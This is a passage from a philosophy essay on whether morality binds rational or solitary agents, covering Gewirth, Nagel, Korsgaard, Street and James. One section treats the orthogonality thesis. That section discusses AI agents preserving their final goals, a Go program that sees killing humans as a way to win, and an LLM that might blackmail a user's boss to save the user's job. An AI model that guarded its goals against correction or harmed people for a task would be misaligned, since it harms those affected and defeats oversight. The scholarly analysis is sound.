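Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated the argument into a formal language and had a program called Isabelle/HOL check the proof. They wanted to show that a computer could reason with a complicated ethical theory, not to defend this one. The program confirms in less than a second that the conclusion follows, but to get that result they had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated:

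- If something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not possible.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. (The familiar principle that "ought implies can" says only that it *is* possible.)

A valid argument can't have true premises and a false conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion of this version must now reject a premise or a definition. The program can't check whether the premises are true, or whether the formal terms have the same meaning as the ordinary words. "Interferes" plainly has a different meaning, because if an earthquake made it impossible for you to stay alive, the second premise would imply that somebody had interfered with you.

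The first premise matters more. Its "ought" doesn't specify who has the obligation, because the formula has no place for that. An egoist will agree that his freedom is good for him and that *he* ought to protect it. But the premise is that he simply ought to have it, and the proof then derives everyone else's duty not to interfere. So the formal version gets from step 4 to step 5 with the help of a premise that an egoist has no reason to accept. This finding is useful because most of Gewirth's critics had objected to the same step.

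### Needing something and having a right to it

Williams, one of those critics, denies that needing freedom commits me to claiming a right to it. He accepts that an agent needs freedom, and that if being an agent is enough to give me a right, it is enough to give everyone that right.

Suppose A thinks "I need freedom, so let others not interfere with mine", and B thinks the same about B's freedom. A has to admit that B is being as reasonable as A. But this means only that B's demand makes sense given what B needs, not that A has a reason to comply. A chess player can see that her opponent's best move is to take her rook, and can even think that he ought to take it, without having any reason to help him.

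Gewirth would reply that if I don't claim a right to my freedom, I accept that other people may take it away, and no agent can accept that. Williams answers that I need not make any rule on the matter, and that silence can count as permission only where there is a system of law. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner on a man attacked by a tiger, who says "I defend against him not my right, but myself." Williams also asks why, if needing something entitles me to forbid interference with it, I shouldn't forbid interference with any of my projects, since I want those to succeed too.

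*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) responds to this last objection by arguing that prudent agents must identify with the role of an agent in general, and so have reason to claim what any agent needs. This has some force, because my purposes will change and I don't know what I will want in ten years. But I can provide for whatever I might come to want without providing for what anyone else might want.

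In reply to the main objection, Beyleveld says that Gewirth argued from what agents ought to do, not from what they want. Any agent must accept that it ought to take the necessary means to its ends or give up those ends. So Albert, because he is an agent, ought to defend his freedom and well-being unless he is willing to lose his ability to act. Brenda ought to defend hers for the same reason. Beyleveld concludes that Albert must accept Brenda's will as the supreme authority over what happens to her. If Albert then overpowers her, he treats his own will as that authority and contradicts himself.

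Beyleveld discusses the objection that an earthquake could also leave Brenda unable to defend herself, yet nobody would say the earthquake had contradicted anything. Perhaps Albert, by overpowering her, likewise only makes it impossible for her to do what she ought to have done. Beyleveld replies that an earthquake has no will, whereas Albert would be making Brenda's authority over herself depend on what he happens to want.

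I doubt this is enough. Albert can hold that Brenda has reason to resist and he has reason to attack, just as each chess player has reason to try to win. They have the same reason in that one principle applies to both, but the principle gives each a reason to look after a different person. To establish Brenda's authority over Albert, the argument seems to need the impersonal "ought" that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add.

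Gewirth's argument does apply to many people. Most of us make protests like "you have no right to do this to me", and anyone who can give no better ground than being a person with a life to lead has to grant the same right to others. An agent that only fights back, like Stirner's man with the tiger, claims no right, so the argument doesn't require it to grant one to anyone else.

### Next week's toothache and somebody else's

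Nagel (1970) argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* that concern for others is a basic requirement of rational action, as concern for one's own future is. Suppose you will have a toothache next week unless you go to the dentist today. Nothing hurts yet, and you may have no desire to go, but most people would still say you have a reason to. To deny it, you would have to think that pain matters only while it is happening, as though the present were special and not just one time among others.

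Nagel thinks that people who ignore the pain of others make a similar mistake. They treat pain as a reason only when it is their own, as though they were something more than one person among others who are equally real. He supports this with the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" If someone were tormenting you, you would resent it as well as dislike it. You would think he had a reason to stop because he was hurting someone. But then you have the same reason to stop when you torment someone else.

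The egoist can reply that he accepts that other people are real. He thinks each person has reason to pursue his or her own good, and he makes no exception for himself, since he expects everyone else to do the same. Enduring pain for someone else also differs from enduring it for my own future, because I am the one who benefits later if I put up with the dentist today, while nothing compensates me if I suffer for your sake.

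Nagel has a good answer to the second point. Someone who cared only about the present could say that nobody compensates him either, because he is in the dentist's chair today and some later version of him will enjoy the healthy tooth. Sidgwick had already noticed that an egoist who asks why he should make sacrifices for other people may face the same question about his own future. But if concern for others and concern for one's own future are justified only together, someone who sees no reason for altruism may conclude that there is none for prudence.

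Nagel later gave up the claim that every genuine reason is a reason for everybody, and *Revisiting Nagel on altruism* (2005) argues that no argument of this kind can work. The half of Nagel's argument about time is easier to defend, and it applies fully to an agent that has always lived alone. If such an agent eats all its seed because next spring doesn't feel real, it makes the mistake Nagel describes.

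### Can a reason be private?

Korsgaard agrees that consistency is not enough. It requires me to admit that your desires are reasons for you, as mine are for me, but it doesn't require me to treat yours as reasons for me too. She adds that even if the argument from consistency worked, it would show that I owe it to myself to respect you, rather than that I owe it to you, as the argument was meant to show.

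Korsgaard's argument begins with the human ability to notice an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. To answer, a person needs some conception of who they are, perhaps as a mother or a citizen, that determines what counts as a reason for them. They might have had a different conception, but they couldn't act without one. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who acts must value being the kind of creature that needs reasons, which she calls valuing one's humanity.

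Korsgaard draws on Wittgenstein's argument that a language nobody else could understand is impossible to get from the value of my humanity to the value of yours. A word has a meaning only if someone can use it wrongly. Korsgaard describes this as a relation between a legislator, who lays down how to use the word, and a citizen, who might disobey. She thinks reasons have the same structure, so that "it takes two to make a reason". The two can be a thinking self and an acting self in one mind, so a person alone can have reasons. But I could also lay down for you any rule I can lay down for myself, just as I could teach you any language I invented.

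Korsgaard argues that people share reasons all the time. If I call your name in the street, you can keep walking, but you will now be ignoring me, which you weren't before. If a student comes to your office and you agree to meet tomorrow at three, it is natural to say that the two of you reasoned together and reached one decision. If reasons were private, each of you would have had to consult your own reasons separately and announce a result, again and again, until the results happened to match. She thinks nobody would describe a discussion of ideas that way, and asks why we should describe a discussion of what to do that way.

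Korsgaard's account of shared reasoning fits friends making plans better than it fits enemies. Two generals who negotiate a truce exchange reasons, and each understands why the other wants the bridge, but neither takes the other's wanting it as a reason to hand it over. Wittgenstein's argument shows at most that you must be able to understand my reasons. Korsgaard needs the stronger claim that they must also move you, or that you are making a mistake if they don't. She asks why shared reasoning shouldn't be what usually happens. Perhaps it is, but an egoist needs only the possibility of understanding someone's reasons without being moved by them.

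In *Wittgenstein, Korsgaard and the Publicity of Reasons*, Joshua Gert reports that Korsgaard now says her argument was only meant to be analogous to Wittgenstein's. Gert thinks Wittgenstein is a poor ally for her in any case, because Wittgenstein rejected the idea that following a rule requires guidance from a mental representation of it, whereas Korsgaard thinks people govern themselves by principles.

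### The agent that doesn't care about being an agent

Gewirth and Korsgaard both try to find norms in what it is to be an agent. David Enoch objected to this strategy in 2006. Korsgaard has proposed that any real action aims to make oneself into a unified person. Enoch supposes that this is true and that nobody can achieve it without being moral. He then imagines someone who lacks that aim and doesn't care. This person moves about, gets what he wants and looks very much like an agent. If told that he isn't really one, he will say that he is quite happy being a "shmagent" who performs "shmactions".

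The rules of chess give you no reason to play chess. If you move a rook diagonally, you aren't playing chess, but that is a criticism only if you had a reason to play chess rather than another game with the same pieces. Similarly, Enoch says that the rules of agency bind you only if you have a reason to be an agent, and that this reason can't come from the rules themselves.

The usual reply is that nobody can decline to be an agent the way they can decline a game of chess. Anyone who asks "why should I be an agent?" is looking for a reason, which is something agents do. Enoch can answer that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to care about winning it. Matthew Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), thinks both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency comes from. In his view, questions about what we have reason to do make sense only from the standpoint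 of an agent, so once the standards of agency have answered them, no further question remains. Hille Paakkunainen argues more simply, in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. Similarly, a woman may have had no particular reason to become a mother, but she still has reason to feed her child.

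These replies work best when "agent" is defined broadly. If an agent is anything that acts for purposes, as in Gewirth's first step, then a shmagent would have no purposes, and it is hard to see how it could object to anything. But having purposes doesn't obviously commit anyone to respecting other people's. Morality follows more easily from a narrower definition, such as a person who aims at the kind of unity that only moral people have, but that definition also makes it easier to ask, as Enoch does, why anyone should want to be such an agent.

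### Caligula without a contradiction

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that things are valuable because creatures value them, and that an agent can be mistaken about its reasons when its judgements don't fit together. But she denies that every possible valuer is committed to moral values. Her example, taken from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is an ideally coherent version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to torture people for fun. He has his facts right, he has thought about the matter as carefully as anyone could, and none of his other values conflicts with this one. Street thinks such a person is possible and would have conclusive reason to torture.

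Korsgaard would say that Caligula can't be coherent. He thinks that torturing people matters, and it matters only because it matters to him. So he has to suppose that he himself matters, as the source of its value, and what makes him such a source is his humanity, which his victims share.

But the source of a thing's value need not be valuable. Hunger makes food worth having to a hungry man, and he doesn't need to value hunger. And if Caligula does value himself, he can also give the egoist's reply to Nagel, granting that his victims matter to themselves.

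Others have defended Kant by pointing out that Street accepts one norm that binds all valuers, whatever they want, which is that they must take the necessary means to their ends. This may be a problem for Street's theory, but the norm gives Caligula no reason to spare his victims, because he already follows it.

Many people object to Street's theory because they find it incredible that Caligula has no reason to stop torturing people. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif 2025) adds five objections to the merits claimed for Street's theory. If the theory is false, torture may be wrong whatever Caligula values, as realists believe. But then his actions are wrong because of a fact about torture that he fails to appreciate, and we would still have to show that he could discover this fact by reasoning from his own point of view.

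Some philosophers who share Street's starting point take a middle position. They think certain reasons apply to all *social* beings because of how they evaluate things. Those reasons might apply to the real Caligula, who cared very much what Romans thought of him, but they would not apply to an agent that had never been social.

### A law with no occasion

The first four steps of Gewirth's argument apply to an agent that has never been social, because it has purposes and needs its health and self-control to achieve them. At step 5 it is supposed to claim a right against other people, but there are none. It can still claim the right conditionally, by holding that if others turned up, they ought not to interfere. Beyleveld thinks this would be enough, because an agent that can imagine another agent has to think of itself as one member of a kind, and the argument can continue from there. So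 the argument requires only that the agent can conceive of other agents, though Davidson would say that nobody could do that without having interacted with others.

In the formal version, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a right as an obligation that no individual interfere, and their formula doesn't exempt the right's holder. In a model with a single individual, which they used to show that their premises are consistent, an agent with a purpose would have a right that only it could violate. If we corrected the formula to say "no *other* individual", the agent would have no right. In their logic, something is obligatory only if it could fail to happen, and nobody else could interfere if nobody else could exist. The corrected formula causes no such problem for Crusoe, because other people could land on his island.

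Kant's example of the false promise also requires a second person. A castaway can work out that the maxim fails Kant's test, but he has no chance to act on it. We might say that the law against false promises still applies to him, just as the rule "feed your children" applies to people without children. They would have to feed any children they had, but while they have none they can't break the rule and deserve no credit for keeping it.

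Whether an isolated agent is already bound by morality or becomes bound only when someone else arrives can affect what it may do now. Suppose that Crusoe, for his own amusement, digs a pit full of stakes on the only path up from the beach, and dies a year before a ship's crew lands and a sailor falls in. If duties to others begin only when an agent has company, Crusoe had no duty to that sailor. But Gewirth's principle requires agents to respect the rights of their "recipients", the people their actions affect, and the sailor is one of them. This seems right, and it means that an isolated agent may have duties to people it will never meet.

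A person can have immoral intentions even when alone. If Crusoe resolves to rob the next person who washes ashore, his maxim fails Kant's test whether or not anyone comes. But a sole sentient being in a world that will never contain another has no one to treat well or badly, has no realistic plan to rob anyone, and has made no promises. If it has duties now, they would have to be duties to itself, which Kant also believed in.

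If a second agent appeared, Kant and Gewirth would say that each owed the other decent treatment from the first moment. Hobbes would require an agreement first, and Hume would require that rules of justice be useful to both. If the newcomer were rational but too weak to resist, Hume would grant it gentle treatment but no rights, whereas Kant and Gewirth would grant it the same rights as anyone. They think the presence of others gives an agent occasions to act on its duties but is not the reason it has them.

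Kant's duty to help others is hard to derive from reasoning alone. He argued that nobody can will a world in which people never help each other, because anyone may one day need help. But one of Hume's self-sufficient beings, sure that it will never need anything from anyone, might happily will such a world. Kant could reply that no finite being can be sure of this. The duty would then depend partly on our being needy, which looks like a fact about our circumstances.

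Korsgaard thinks the newcomer would create a reason by speaking, not just trigger a duty that already existed, because we can't easily stop ourselves from understanding someone who speaks our language. A never-social agent knows no one else's language, so at first it would hear the newcomer's words only as noise. Korsgaard thinks a cry of pain can have the same effect as words, and that this is how animals put us under obligations. A person who grew up among other people can hardly help hearing a cry as a call for help, but an agent whose ancestors all lived alone might hear it as a sign of danger or food. The newcomer would then not yet have given the agent a reason, if giving one depends on being understood.

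## Do more intelligent agents have better goals?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason can show us how to get what we want but cannot make us want anything. If he is right, greater intelligence helps an agent pursue its aims but does not improve them. On this view, an agent that hears a cry of pain as mere noise could, if it were intelligent enough, work out what the cry means, but it still might not care.

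### The slave of the passions

Hume recognises two kinds of reasoning, one that compares ideas, as in arithmetic, and one that finds causes and effects. He thinks that neither motivates anyone on its own, and he calls reason the "slave of the passions". A merchant adds up what he owes a customer because he wants to pay the right amount. Learning that a berry relieves fever matters only to a person who has a fever or cares about someone who does.

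In the *Enquiry*, Hume argues that every series of reasons for wanting something ends in something a person wants for its own sake. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give.

Hume also argues that desires can't be false. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but he says a desire represents nothing. We may call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, such as a longing for a fruit one wrongly thinks is delicious, or if one chooses means that won't satisfy it. Without such a mistake, he says, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

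The argument about representation is doubtful, because anger at someone seems to represent that person as having done wrong. The argument from the exercising man is better, but it shows only that explanations end in something the man wants for its own sake. It does not rule out that reasoning produced that want. Nagel would say that a person can come to want a trip to the dentist because he sees that he has a reason to go.

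### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applied a similar idea to artificial minds. A philosopher then at Oxford, he wanted to correct the assumption that a very intelligent machine would want roughly what people want. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, at right angles to each other. A machine could be far cleverer than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on an island. The argument runs roughly as follows:

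1. Intelligence is skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends.
2. An agent can use this skill for any goal. Knowing how crowds behave is as useful for causing a stampede as for preventing one.
3. Greater skill changes the agent's beliefs and its choice of means. It doesn't change a final goal unless the agent has some motive to change it.
4. An agent that considers replacing its final goal has to judge the replacement by the goal it has now. A machine that wants paperclips will foresee that if it came to want something else, it would make fewer paperclips.
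5. So an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, and would usually keep it.

There are some uninteresting exceptions. An agent that wanted to be unintelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a very simple agent couldn't store a very complicated goal.

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, defended the thesis in 2013 by examining what follows from denying it. An "oracle" would be a machine that only predicts the results of plans, and does so extremely well. A person of ordinary intelligence with a horrible goal could describe a hundred plans to it, ask which would work best, and carry that one out. Together, they would act as a highly intelligent agent with a horrible goal. Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible has to explain why the oracle couldn't exist, or why it would fail for that person.

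A single mind that plans well has to predict the results of plans it will reject, including horrible ones. It is hard to see why it would lose this ability if it wanted the horrible results. This is a reply to the objection that a single mind might differ from a case where the intelligence is in one place and the goal in another.

Armstrong adds that people who built a machine for a bad purpose would try to stop it from becoming moral. If intelligence always led to morality, they would always fail, however clever they were.

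### Reasons to change a goal

The fourth step is only that an agent would *usually* keep its final goal. Bostrom describes several situations in which it would not, and the most important involve other agents. If others can see an agent's goals, they may refuse to make deals with one that keeps promises only when it benefits from doing so. Such an agent could do better by making promise-keeping a final goal. This resembles Joyce's account of why natural selection favoured a belief in moral prohibitions, except that here the agent makes the change on purpose.

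Threats can have the same effect. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a more powerful machine capturing the paperclip-maker and ordering it to care about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip-maker obeys because that leads to more paperclips.

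Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, therefore distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version is that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, and cases like these refute it. The weak version is only that, for almost any such pair, some environment allows the combination.

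An agent that had always been alone would have no partners to reassure or captors to appease. So intelligence can lead to something like honesty, but this depends on the agent having others to deal with.

### A possibility, not a prediction

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee morality, but the two could still tend to go together. Height and skill at basketball tend to go together, for example, though a tall person can be very bad at it.

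Myers and Everett (2026) argue in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that more capable current AI systems do tend to agree better with human moral judgements. They attribute this largely to companies training the systems to agree, rather than to greater intelligence.

Writers sometimes infer more from the orthogonality thesis than it supports. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states that good goals "will not emerge automatically" as a system gets smarter, but if the thesis is only about what is possible, it implies that they *need* not emerge. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the claim about possibility and then rely on a stronger one, which makes hostile machines seem more likely than the argument shows. Whether intelligent agents usually become moral is a separate question that depends on how the agents came about.

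### Would moral truths move whoever grasped them?

Someone who believes in moral facts might expect a more intelligent agent to discover more of them, as it would discover more facts about chemistry. But Häggström points out that the existence of moral facts would not be enough to make the agent behave well. The agent would also have to be able to learn them and be moved by them more strongly than by its other motives. Socrates thought that knowing the good was enough, because nobody does wrong knowingly. Hume denied that a belief could move anyone without a desire.

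Bostrom argues that the thesis could survive even if Hume were wrong. An agent might have some other desire that always outweighed its moral beliefs. Or it might be extremely good at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand moral facts. He compares such an agent to a man the philosopher Derek Parfit invented, who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, and he may be, but he could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

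A realist can reply that an agent that can't recognize a whole class of truths isn't very intelligent, since intelligence includes forming accurate beliefs. This is a fair objection to a definition of intelligence that mentions only planning. But an agent could perhaps learn moral truths without being moved by them. A severely depressed person may still believe that he ought to call a friend in trouble, yet feel no inclination to do it. The realist could answer that he would feel inclined to call if he were well. In that case, moral belief moves only agents whose motives work in a certain way, and we need some reason to think that every intelligent agent's motives work that way.

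### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer gives a different account of how reasoning could improve an agent's aims. He says that evolution gave our ancestors concern for relatives and partners, and that they began to demand justifications from one another once they could talk. A man who takes the largest share of the meat has to give his companions a reason they could accept from anyone, such as that he did most of the work. He can't win them over by saying that he likes meat.

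Once people accept that a justification has to be impartial within their group, they can ask why impartiality should stop there. Singer thinks they will find no good answer, and that consistent reasoning leads them to give equal consideration to the interests of every creature that can feel. He compares reason to an escalator because people who step onto it can't choose in advance where it will take them.

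People have used arguments like this against slavery and cruelty to animals. But someone can follow the reasoning without caring about the conclusion, or give impartial reasons in public and ignore them in private. If people act on the argument because they dislike being inconsistent, Hume could say that this dislike is another desire, and that they are using reason to satisfy it.

The first step also requires companions, because an agent that has never been social never has to justify its share of the meat to others. Singer believes that reason could discover the equal importance of everyone's interests without help from sympathy, but in his account humans start towards that idea by arguing within a group.

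Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) model something similar mathematically in *Bounded Morality*. In their model, an agent with more time, information and computing power can take more beings into account and follow the effects of its actions further. However, the model starts with a fixed measure of welfare, and greater capacity lets the agent approximate that measure better. If the measure covered only the agent's own comfort, greater capacity would presumably make the agent more comfortable. Kanwal and colleagues say they don't argue for any particular values.

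### The general and the foot soldier

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that supporters of the orthogonality thesis use "intelligence" in two senses. When they warn that a superintelligent machine would escape human control, they mean a machine that surpasses people at almost every mental task, which presumably includes thinking about ethics. But when they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean skill at achieving a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for intelligence in the second sense but doubt it for the first, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a mind that surpassed ours should be able to do the same.

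They compare a foot soldier, who carries out orders well, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They also imagine a superb Go-playing program that realises it would win more often if it killed all humans. They ask why a program that can think of that couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström replies that the program could certainly consider the thought that something matters more than winning, but might reject it. Intelligence helps an agent avoid false beliefs as well as reach true ones, so a clever agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program takes "matters" to mean "leads to more wins", then it is false that anything matters more than winning. He admits that this assumes "matters" has no meaning independent of the agent's goals, which a moral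 realist would deny.

Müller and Cannon's example of the general is a poor one, because she wants to win the war throughout and changes only her means. Their example of an adult who lets a child win at chess, because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, is better, but that adult already cared about the child.

Häggström's side has a problem too. When a biologist asked him why the paperclip-maker couldn't come to see that ecosystems were worthier than paperclips, he answered that if it did, its goal must always have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along. If we accept this answer, nothing an agent did could show that reflection had changed its final goal. This protects the thesis but makes it less informative about agents like us, who often don't know our final goals.

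### Working out what one wants

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) starts with agents that are unsure of their goals. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so a machine with a complicated goal would have to work out some of the answers itself.

This leads to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen's solution is that an agent can adjust its goals and beliefs until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed. Dickens's Scrooge seems to do something like this when he comes to value warmth and company above money.

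An agent's goals also have to fit together over time. Sharon Street imagined a woman called Hortense who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. But she knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and want to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen concludes that a coherent planner has to cooperate with its future selves.

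He then extends this to others. A program can be copied or split, so there may be no sharp line between its future self and its descendant. He argues that there is also no sharp line between its goals and those of the people who designed it, or between their goals and everyone else's. A program trying to make its own goals coherent would end up trying to reconcile everyone's, which he thinks is ethical reasoning.

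The last part of Petersen's argument is the weakest. A translator may need to know what an author meant, but doesn't have to adopt the author's ambitions, let alone those of everyone who influenced the author. And the lack of a sharp line between two people's goals doesn't show that both deserve equal weight. Petersen concedes that coherence alone might not rule out a Caligula whose goals are consistent, and that his argument wouldn't apply to a machine with a simple, exactly specified goal. He put the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

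The part about coherence over time applies to an agent that is alone. It may have to work out what it wants, and it can't do that well while undermining its own plans from one day to the next. But if nobody made it and nobody lives near it, it has no one else's goals to reconcile with its own.

### Knowing what is relevant

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects to separating intelligence from values. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and real life offers many more possibilities than chess. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen says it uses its values to decide what to attend to. An animal spits out a bitter berry without investigating whether it is poisonous, because bitterness both predicts harm and counts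 as bad. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have to consider every possible obstacle to making them, from hurricanes to nesting birds, and would never finish.

This may show that an intelligent agent needs values, but it doesn't show that any of them have to be moral. Heylighen traces values to the need of living things to maintain themselves, and says that natural selection promotes selfishness, since at the most basic level an organism cares only about its own survival and that of its offspring. An octopus has to know which crevices are worth searching, but it can know this without caring about anyone. An agent that had never been social could have all the values it needed to pick out what is relevant and still have no concern for others.

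Chess is also a doubtful example, because computers whose only aim is to win play it better than any human. Like humans, they can't examine every sequence of moves, so they judge which positions look promising. Heylighen can reply that shortcuts which work in one game don't carry over to the open world. If so, an agent in the open world may need many values instead of one, but they could all be selfish.

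Heylighen also argues that the thesis doesn't apply to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they learn human values along with human knowledge. A program that has learned to continue human writing will probably complete "Killing innocent people is" with "wrong". But it gets its values from the people who wrote the texts, so it is more like Crusoe, who took his morality from York to the island, than like an agent that has never been social. Learning from people doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Heylighen acknowledges that such a program, asked to save a user's job, might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and would need further training not to.

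### Clever people

If intelligence improved people's aims, we might expect those who score higher on intelligence tests to behave better. People with strong psychopathic traits tend to lack empathy and remorse, but Myers and Everett cite research suggesting that they can be highly intelligent and can understand moral norms quite well without feeling moved to follow them.

If that is right, a clever person can know that an act is wrong and not care. This counts against the claim that intelligence guarantees moral motives, but cleverer people could still usually be kinder.

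People with psychopathy grow up among others, so a social upbringing doesn't guarantee concern for others either. Because everyone has a social upbringing, evidence from humans is hard to interpret. Even a strong link between intelligence and good conduct might show only that clever children learn their society's rules faster.

### Tom and OmegaAI

Many people nevertheless expect intelligence and morality to go together. Myers and Everett ran nine experiments with about 3,900 British participants. In several, participants read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. To avoid confusion, some versions defined intelligence as just the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are.

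In one study, 362 people rated an agent of very low intelligence on scales from 1 to 7, then rated it again after reading that a breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent. Some questions were about moral competence, such as understanding norms, and others were about moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm.

| Rating | Average change for Tom | Average change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
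| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (possibly chance) | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

(The figures for OmegaAI are sums of two estimates that Myers and Everett report.) Expecting more competence is reasonable, since understanding norms requires intelligence. The expected rise in motivation is harder to justify, because participants had learned only that the agent was better at getting what it wanted. The expected fall in danger is less certain than the other results, because in another experiment, when participants said directly how the breakthrough would change the agent, they expected both Tom and OmegaAI to become more dangerous as well as more trustworthy.

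Myers and Everett call this belief a "moral illusion" of intelligence. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. People might give a very stupid machine a low score for moral motivation because they think it has no motives at all, like a toaster. They might then score the improved machine higher only because it now seems able to want something. This would also explain why the change was larger for OmegaAI than for Tom, who had human motives from the start.

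The experiments are evidence about what people believe, not about whether they are right. The participants also inferred intelligence from morality, and rated an immoral Tom less intelligent than an equally immoral machine. People who think this way will tend to find it natural that morality comes with intelligence.

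## Could an agent that is alone do wrong?

Kant and Gewirth thought morality binds every rational agent, but their arguments deal mostly with promises and rights, which need at least two parties. A sole sentient being has nobody to deceive or rob. If it can do wrong, it can only do so by wronging itself, by wronging something that can't feel, or by acting wrongly without wronging anyone.

### A world with one mind in it

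William James, in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, an address of 1891, begins with a world that contains only physical objects, with no God and nobody watching. He says there would be no sense in calling one state of that world better than another, because "better" isn't a physical relation. He then adds a single sentient being. Things can now be good or bad, because there is someone to feel that they are. James calls this situation a "moral solitude", and his argument about it runs roughly as follows:

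1. Nothing is good or bad unless some mind feels it to be so.
2. A sole sentient being has the only mind there is.
3. So whatever it feels to be good is good, and there is no standard by which it could be mistaken.

The being's ideals can still conflict. Suppose it loves both sleep and the stars, and sleeps through every clear night. James thinks some ideals have a deeper appeal than others, and that the being will keep regretting it if it neglects the deeper ones. Darwin explains remorse in a similar way, but he requires a lasting instinct, whereas James requires only a strongly felt ideal. The being has to organise its life around such ideals or stay unhappy. But James counts whatever arrangement it settles into as right, so he would have no ground for saying it had got worse if it stopped caring about the stars.

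If there is a second being but the two ignore each other, James says, the same thing may be good for one and bad for the other, and neither opinion is more correct. He holds that obligation arises only when somebody actually makes a claim, and that every claim creates some obligation. Any demand by any creature, however weak, ought to be met unless another creature demands the opposite. On this view, Hume's rational but powerless creatures would have a claim on us as soon as they wanted something. James says that a rock with two people on it who loved each other would have as complete a moral life as any world could, even if nothing else were left in the universe.

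His rule also gives weight to cruel wishes. Caligula's wish to torture someone would create some obligation to let him, although the victim's wish not to be tortured would presumably outweigh it. Most people would say that Caligula's wish counts for nothing.

A realist can agree with James that nothing would be good or bad in a world without minds, and still deny that a solitary mind decides what is good. Nothing is nourishing in a world without living things, but a sheep can be wrong about which plants will nourish it. Similarly, a solitary being that starves itself because it feels that hunger is noble might be ruining a life that could have gone well. James could answer that we know what "nourishing" means because we can check whether the sheep stays healthy, and ask what corresponds to health in the case of goodness. The realist has to name something, such as freedom from pain, and claim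 that it is good for the being whatever the being thinks. James would say that nothing could make this true. Realists disagree with Sharon Street about the same issue in populated worlds, and imagining a solitary being does little to settle it.

However, James's reason for saying that the being can't be mistaken is weak even if there are no independent truths about value. He says truth requires a standard outside the thinker, but a later judgement can correct an earlier one, as it does for Ludwig's walker, who sees that what looked like a man on the hillside is a tree. Suppose the being spends ten years building a tower because it feels that height is splendid, then climbs to the top and finds that it doesn't care about height. It would naturally say that it had been wrong about what was worth doing, but James has to say that the tower was good for ten years and then stopped being good.

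He also says that ethics, like physics, can contain no final truth until the last man has had his experience. If experience can correct the ideals of the human race, it can presumably correct those of one being. Still, someone who builds a tower and is disappointed by it has misjudged what would satisfy them, and we wouldn't normally call that doing wrong.

James says only that a moral solitude contains no "outward" obligation. On his rule, every demand creates an obligation, and a being that wants something from itself also seems to make a demand. It would then owe something to itself, if it is possible to owe oneself anything.

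### Owing oneself five dollars

If you owe me five dollars, I can let you off. If I owe myself five dollars, I can let myself off whenever I like, so it is hard to see how the debt binds me. The philosopher Marcus Singer turned this puzzle into an argument in 1959:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A.
3. No one can release himself from an obligation.
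4. So no one has a duty to himself.

If A and B are the same person, then by the first two premises, a duty to himself would give him the power to release himself from it. By the third, nobody has that power.

The argument is about duties to oneself, not duties to others such as keeping a promise to a friend. Timmermann (2006), in *Kantian Duties to the Self, Explained and Defended*, calls them "desert-island duties" because they would apply even to someone cut off from humanity for ever.

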